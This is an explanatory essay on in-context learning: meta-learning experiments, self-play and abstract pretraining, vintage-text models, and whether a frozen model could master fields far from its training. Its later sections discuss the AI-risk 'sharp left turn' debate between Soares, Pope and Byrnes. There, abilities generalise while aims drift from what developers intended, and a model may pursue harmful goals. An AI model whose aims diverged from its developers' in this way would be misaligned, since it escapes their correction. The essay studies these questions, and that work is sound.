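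This can happen because guessing at random after an opening that almost never occurs in training would hardly change a network's average loss. Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer failed on very rare wave frequencies, which fits this pattern. Li and Teng prove that the second term can't be much improved in the worst case, but the extra error is only of order η when averaged over tasks in proportion to their weights. A network can therefore score very well on a typical mix of tasks and still do badly on a rare one. The bound doesn't show how often trained networks come close to the worst case.

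*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an older, more discouraging result from Sterkenburg, who found that no computable approximation to Solomonoff induction can have any of its optimality properties.

### Choosing which programs to learn from

How often useful programs occur in the prior may matter more in practice than whether the prior includes every program. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two transformers together from random weights. One wrote programs, and the other, the learner, trained to predict their outputs. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the first for programs whose outputs would move the learner's weights in the direction they had recently been moving. This favours patterns the learner can learn but has not yet mastered.

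The learner was then given six held-out tasks in its context, without further training. With enough examples, it was almost always right at reversing strings, looking up an item's partner and simulating a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed). It also improved at finding the maximum, minimum and sum of numbers. For sums, it got the four lower bits right after about four examples and the four higher bits after about eight.

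A model trained on a fixed random distribution over the same programs showed little sign of in-context learning. None of 164 million programs from that distribution produced a Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence, whereas the trained generator had found all four kinds by round 512. Both distributions could in principle produce any program, so the difference came from which programs the learner actually saw.

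The self-play models were better at predicting images, music and speech, but models trained on artificial grammars were better on text and code. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights. None trained on natural data, though the researchers used performance on text and DNA to choose the training settings.

### Learning by trial and error

In all these experiments, the examples are already in the context, but an agent has to produce its own by acting and observing the results, as models must in ARC-AGI-3. In 2016, Duan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to do this through reinforcement learning across many problems.

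Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried imitation instead, in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded its progress from clumsy early attempts to skilled later ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records, with a context long enough to cover several attempts. Because the actions improve over the course of a record, the model has to imitate the improvement to predict them well. With its weights frozen, the transformer got better from one attempt to the next on new tasks, such as finding a goal in a new place in a dark room. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour did not. The new tasks were variations on the training tasks, so the result shows learning only within familiar kinds of task.

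More recent work applies the idea to language models. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned models on interactions from several kinds of information-gathering task, such as guessing games. The models then did better on kinds of task not used in the fine-tuning, with no further change to their weights. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes training over several attempts at the same problem, with rewards that also depend on later attempts, so an early failure can be worthwhile if it reveals something useful. Between attempts, the model writes a reflection that stays in its context.

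Transfer to a kind of game left out of fine-tuning is broader than transfer to a new goal in the same room. But these language models' pretraining data already covered many games and strategies, so fine-tuning may have trained them to use methods they had already learned.

### A brief warm-up on abstract data

Developers could also add abstract tasks to the training of an ordinary language model. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models to work out the final contents of a stack after a sequence of operations. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", for example, the stack contains A and C, because the pop removes B. The models then trained on ordinary text. The warm-up was equivalent to about 1% of the training tokens.

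The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions that require several facts from the supplied paragraphs. On one benchmark, the warm-up raised the score of a model with 135 million weights by 3.9 points on F₁, a measure of overlap with the right answer. The gains came mainly on questions where each step depends on the previous one. The warmed-up models were no better at predicting text, so the usual training loss would not have shown the difference.

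The benefit depended on the data structure and on when the training happened. Models warmed up on a queue, where "pop" removes the oldest item instead of the newest, did worse than models with no warm-up. Stack training helped most when it came before language training, and that advantage lasted through billions of tokens of text. It helped less in the middle of language training and gave no average benefit afterward.

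This is only indirect evidence about in-context learning, because Shinnick and colleagues measured the gains after fine-tuning on 20,000 questions. But it suggests that what a model can learn later depends on the order of its training data as well as its content. The sharp difference in results between a stack and a queue also counts against the idea that abstract data makes a model a better learner in general.

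### A wider limit

No amount of variety in the training tasks can produce a learner that is best at everything. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) explains that, according to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning algorithm can outperform all others across all possible tasks without assumptions about how the data arises. The theorem applies to both hand-designed and trained algorithms. Engineers build assumptions into a decision tree, whereas TabPFN gets its assumptions mainly from its synthetic tasks, Rezaee notes.

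Training on varied tasks therefore seems to widen the limit on what a model can learn from its context without removing it. With a universal prior, there is also no clear boundary between the rules a network can learn and those it can't. Solomonoff's predictor could eventually learn any computable rule, but a network that approximates it may fail on rules that are rare in its training, and its average loss would not show which ones.

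Even with this limit, a network can be general enough for most practical purposes. TabPFN, for example, is more accurate than the older methods on most small tables. When the limit did matter, as with tables that contain new groups, the developers extended it by changing the generator and training a new network.

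## Does a trained origin limit what a model could learn after deployment?

TabPFN's developers improved its performance on unfamiliar kinds of table by changing the training data and training another network. A language model with fixed weights can't be retrained during a conversation, so it can learn only from its context, including the text it writes there.

Some people who study AI risk worry that a capable system could still come to master fields far from its training. They have argued about this mostly by comparing AI with human evolution, and have said surprisingly little about in-context learning.

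### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) expects AI systems to start working well at some point "in domains really far beyond the environments of their training", which he calls the sharp left turn. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favored our ancestors for passing on their genes and never for building rockets, but their descendants still reached the Moon.

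Soares's larger claim is that an AI's abilities will carry over to new domains but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the aims its developers intended, will not. Similarly, selection gave humans hunger and sexual desire, which helped to spread their genes, but not the aim of spreading them, and people later invented contraception. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons work everywhere, but that nothing comparable pulls a system's aims towards those of its developers.

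The post doesn't mention in-context learning or specify whether the system's weights would still be changing. A frozen model that mastered a new science from its prompt would be only one way for the prediction to come true.

### What made humans different

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that human abilities grew rapidly for a reason that does not apply to AI training. Animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes but pass on only small genetic changes. Human culture removed that limit by passing on what people learn. Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

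To repeat this, a developer would have to build a learner inside the main training process, give it about "billions of times greater optimization power" than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope considers that a terrible use of computing power. He cites a well-known meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop. Later researchers removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance.

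Pope never mentions in-context learning either, though it is an inner learner produced by an outer one. *Gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the theory that language models run gradient descent on their activations. If the theory is true, in-context learning is "an accidental mesa-optimizer", an optimiser that arises inside a trained system without anyone designing it.

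It would be a small one by Pope's measure. If each token counts as one step of learning, a context of a million tokens allows a million steps, less than a thousandth of the 1.2 billion half-second steps in a human generation. The comparison is rough, since nobody knows how a token compares with half a second of experience. In-context learning also resembles animal learning before culture, because everything in the activations disappears when the context ends. A system that passes notes to later conversations comes closer to culture.

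Pope also expects that AIs will have difficulty becoming competent in a new domain without data from it. But a user can put that data in the prompt, so this restricts a deployed model less than it might seem.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope goes too far in dismissing evolution as evidence altogether, since the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. The objection is fair, but an analogy weakens as the mechanisms diverge. A frozen model with one context lacks both the enormous number of updates and the means of passing on their results.

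### Open-ended learning

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a loose analogy for AI training, but thinks Pope leaves out much of what makes progress open-ended. He argues that people generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can judge whether an idea is coherent. Byrnes rejects the claim that new data is the main bottleneck, because judgement determines which data is worth collecting and what to make of it.

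Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models could accumulate ideas only during training or within a context window, and that the window was "far more limited than weight updates". He saw the sharp left turn as the arrival of open-ended learning, which he expected a future training method to bring.

Byrnes made the case in more detail in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026). He asks whether a model with a giant textbook on an entirely new science in its context could understand, criticise and extend the field without any change to its weights, and answers "absolutely not".

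Byrnes's reason is that a frozen network is limited in what it can compute. A deep Q network, for example, learns to play Atari games by changing its weights over millions of steps. If a transformer were trained on a record of that progress and then frozen, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates in its activations alone to keep improving as the deep Q network would. An ideal Solomonoff predictor could do this because it considers every program, but a transformer is restricted to what its layers can compute. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning may imitate a few such updates, citing von Oswald and colleagues, but he hesitates to take the algorithm-distillation results of Laskin and colleagues at face value.

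The answer about the textbook is an opinion, and the nearest published tests are much less demanding. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* overview, the benchmark's contexts contain invented game rules and financial instruments. But these contexts are far shorter than a textbook and resemble familiar kinds of document. Models meet most of the individual requirements in these tasks, and they have worked out the hidden rules of ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them. So a frozen model can pick up new rules, but nobody has tested Byrnes's claim, which is about a whole new field and the equivalent of years of growth.

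### An argument from the training data

Soares, Pope and Byrnes do not base their cases on experiments that vary the training data. Those experiments suggest an argument of their own:

1. Training determines what kind of in-context learner a model becomes.
2. That learner has limits, so there are tasks it cannot learn from any context.
3. While the weights stay fixed, nothing in a context can replace that learner with a different one.
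4. What a deployed model gains from its context therefore stays within what training rewarded.

If the argument worked, it would be a strong reason to doubt that a sharp left turn could happen in a frozen model, because the model would need more training to gain abilities far from its training data.

Experiments on small models strongly support the claim that training determines what kind of learner a model becomes. In the Omniglot experiments, changing only the data was enough to make in-context learning appear or disappear. In regression models, changing only the number of training tasks determined whether a model could fit new ones. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan compare storing information in weights to genetic evolution, which suits stable features of an environment. They compare in-context learning to an animal's ability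 to adapt within its lifetime, which helps when the environment is volatile. Their analogy is narrower than Soares's use of evolution and fits the experiments better.

Besides the data, a network's architecture and width, the penalty on its weights and the length of its training affected the outcome. The claim holds only if "training" includes all of these, and for the leading language models it is still an inference from smaller systems.

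### Models that have never seen a computer program

A finite network has limits, but they are hard to find in a language model because almost every kind of task appears somewhere on the web. One way to avoid this problem is to train a model only on old text.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether such "vintage" models could learn to write Python programs from a few example functions in the prompt, giving each model 100 attempts at every problem. For comparison, they trained models with the same architecture on web text, which includes code.

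The vintage models solved far fewer problems. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message with a rotation cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Performance improved slowly but steadily with scale.

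This comes close to leaving a whole family of tasks out of a language model's training. It suggests a limit that depends on the training data but is not absolute, since the vintage models could do a little programming. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the web-trained models had already learned Python, so their scores do not measure learning from context alone. Much of the old text also contains scanning errors, and talkie did worse than its web-trained twin even after the researchers removed test questions that no one could have answered in 1930. Some later text slipped into the training data, and talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency from it. Ciphers and subtraction were also familiar long before 1931, so the notation was newer to the model than the idea.

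Models have mostly done badly on harder tests. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, published in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports on a model that Michael Hla trained only on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics without making progress.

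That failure is weak evidence about the effect of the training data in particular. Few people with a modern education could derive relativity from the same hints. A model of similar size trained on modern text, with relativity and quantum theory removed, might fail too.

### Can a context change the learner?

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a transformer block can respond to its context as if the context had changed the weights of its perceptron. The algebra is short. Let a be the vector that attention would pass to the perceptron without the context, and let the context change it to a + d. If the perceptron's first layer multiplies its input by the weight matrix W, then

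W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ/‖a‖²) a

The right-hand side is what a layer with altered weights would compute without the context. For example, with single numbers, a weight of 2 applied to an input of 3 + 1 gives 8, and so does a weight of 2⅔ applied to 3.

The identity holds for any context, even a useless one, so it does not show that the implied change is an improvement. Whether the change helps depends on d, which the trained attention weights compute. But the identity weakens the idea that a model can learn little from its context just because its weights are fixed.

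Earlier parts of a context can also affect how well a model learns from later parts. For instance, GPT-5.1 solved more CL-bench tasks after writing out the rules in the context. The underlying learner is the same in the sense that training has fixed how the model behaves in each context. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token contexts than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can check what a model would do in all of them.

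### What training rewards and what it produces

The argument's conclusion would not follow even if all its premises were true. A learner's gains are limited by what it can do, and it may be able to do more than its training rewarded. Goddard and colleagues trained regression models on vectors from a wide cap of a sphere, and the models also fitted vectors pointing in almost the opposite direction. Training had rewarded a method on part of the sphere, and that method happened to work on the rest. A model can also fail to learn something its training included. In Yadlowsky and colleagues' experiment, waves with extreme frequencies were part of the training distribution but were so rare that the model never learned to predict them.

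Evolution shaped the human brain and the brain has limits, but people still learned rocket engineering, which evolution never rewarded. Soares's analogy is therefore a good counterexample to the general argument that a system with limits can learn only what the process that shaped it rewarded. The analogy gives much less reason to think that a frozen model would get as far as people did, because people's brains kept changing and their culture preserved the results.

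A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that a deployed model's trained procedure limits what the model can gain from a context. But this conclusion is almost uninformative until someone measures what the procedure can do, and it also faces several objections.

### Every learner has a prior

A critic could accept the weaker conclusion but find it uninteresting, because every kind of learning, not just in-context learning, has limits that come from its origin. All learners, including people, start with some assumptions about what they are likely to encounter, and no learner is best at everything.

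That is correct, but the source of the limits still matters in practice. A model's prior comes largely from data that developers choose, so they can study and change it, which nobody can do with the brain's evolutionary history.

People's limits also shift more as they learn. A 15-year-old who spends the next 20 years in a field may become a world expert, and Byrnes argues that no system of notes could substitute for those years. A frozen model starts every context with the same weights. This comparison concerns how far each can move from its starting point, and it is partly unfair because the model may start with more knowledge of the field than the expert will ever have.

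### A broad prior can still surprise its developers

A model's training can cover tasks that its developers never expected it to handle. Nobody has listed the tasks implicit in trillions of tokens of text, and familiar operations can combine into vast numbers of new ones. A model could therefore do something that no one foresaw without going beyond its prior. This may be enough for Soares's worry to apply, since the danger he describes does not depend on whether the new ability was entirely absent from training.

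Long contexts strengthen the objection. For a Bayesian learner comparing one task with the alternatives,

posterior odds = prior odds × 2ᵇ

where b is the number of bits of evidence for that task in the context. Suppose the prior odds are one to a trillion. About 40 bits of evidence make the odds even, and another 20 raise them to about a million to one. If each example supplies one bit, 60 examples are enough. A longer context window can thus make very improbable tasks learnable without any change to the weights.

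Real networks may fall well short of this calculation, especially on tasks that were rare in training, and no amount of evidence helps if a task's prior is zero. In a comment on the 2026 post, Byrnes makes a similar point about a transformer that has to imitate another learning algorithm, such as the deep Q network's. He thinks the true algorithm lies far outside the hypotheses open to the transformer, "regardless of context size".

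Even if he is right about learning algorithms, no one knows which fields a model couldn't learn. A new science would share logic, measurement and much of its mathematics with existing ones, so a model might already have most of what it needs to follow a textbook on it. Extending the field would presumably be harder. A broad prior is therefore a good reason to distrust confident claims about what a model cannot learn, though it doesn't show that the model can learn any particular thing.

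### Following a written program

A computer processor's circuits are fixed, like a frozen model's weights, but it can run programs its designers never imagined. A model that follows written instructions and records its intermediate results can do something similar.

Suppose a prompt gives the rule "replace the first ab with ba, and repeat until there is no ab left". Starting from "abab", a model would write "baab", then "baba", then "bbaa", and stop. It has sorted the letters without being told to sort, and it need not have seen sorting before. With more rules and unlimited room to write, this kind of rewriting can express any computation, so a model that applied such rules reliably could in principle carry out any computable procedure from its context, including ones that its training never contained.

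In practice, errors and the size of the context set limits. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 99.9% and never checks its work will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about 0.005% of the time. Checking can improve these odds, but the working still has to fit in the context. To simulate a million updates of a network with a million weights, a model would have to write out a trillion numbers. This supports Byrnes's argument for the example he chose. He states in a footnote that the argument is the same for 10,000 forward passes of step-by-step reasoning as for one.

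But a model, like a mathematician, can discover something without simulating another network. It does need a way to find the right procedure when no one has supplied it. Byrnes's review noted that AI had not yet autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture. Since then, in May 2026, AI has disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search. Mullainathan adds that it drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

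The result was new, but the model may have reached it with a kind of reasoning it learned in training. Byrnes thinks that developers probably trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 on problems with known answers, which would have rewarded effective reasoning directly. Mathematics also lets a model check many of its own steps, so success there does not show that a model could develop an unfamiliar field where checking is harder. It does show that a model trained on solved problems can solve a problem that no one has solved before.

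### Ability and aims

Even a firm limit on what a model can learn would not guarantee anything about what it will try to do. Soares calls a system's objective a "free parameter", meaning a system could get very good at understanding the world while pursuing almost any goal. The experiments with urns, labels and regression do not test this claim, because their networks only predict the next item. A model that can learn only familiar kinds of task could still perform one for a harmful purpose. A prompt can also affect a model's purpose, for example by giving it a role to play.

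Byrnes also describes a more hopeful view, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge. People often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. If a model acquires such preferences in training, they could guide it in situations that its developers never anticipated. Byrnes doubts that the preferences would survive if the model kept discovering new ideas and options, each of which might change how it understood its original instructions.

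A limit on in-context learning would reduce that risk. A model that can't go far beyond its training within one context will come up with fewer options that nobody has tested its preferences on. The limit wouldn't help with a model whose aims were already wrong at release.
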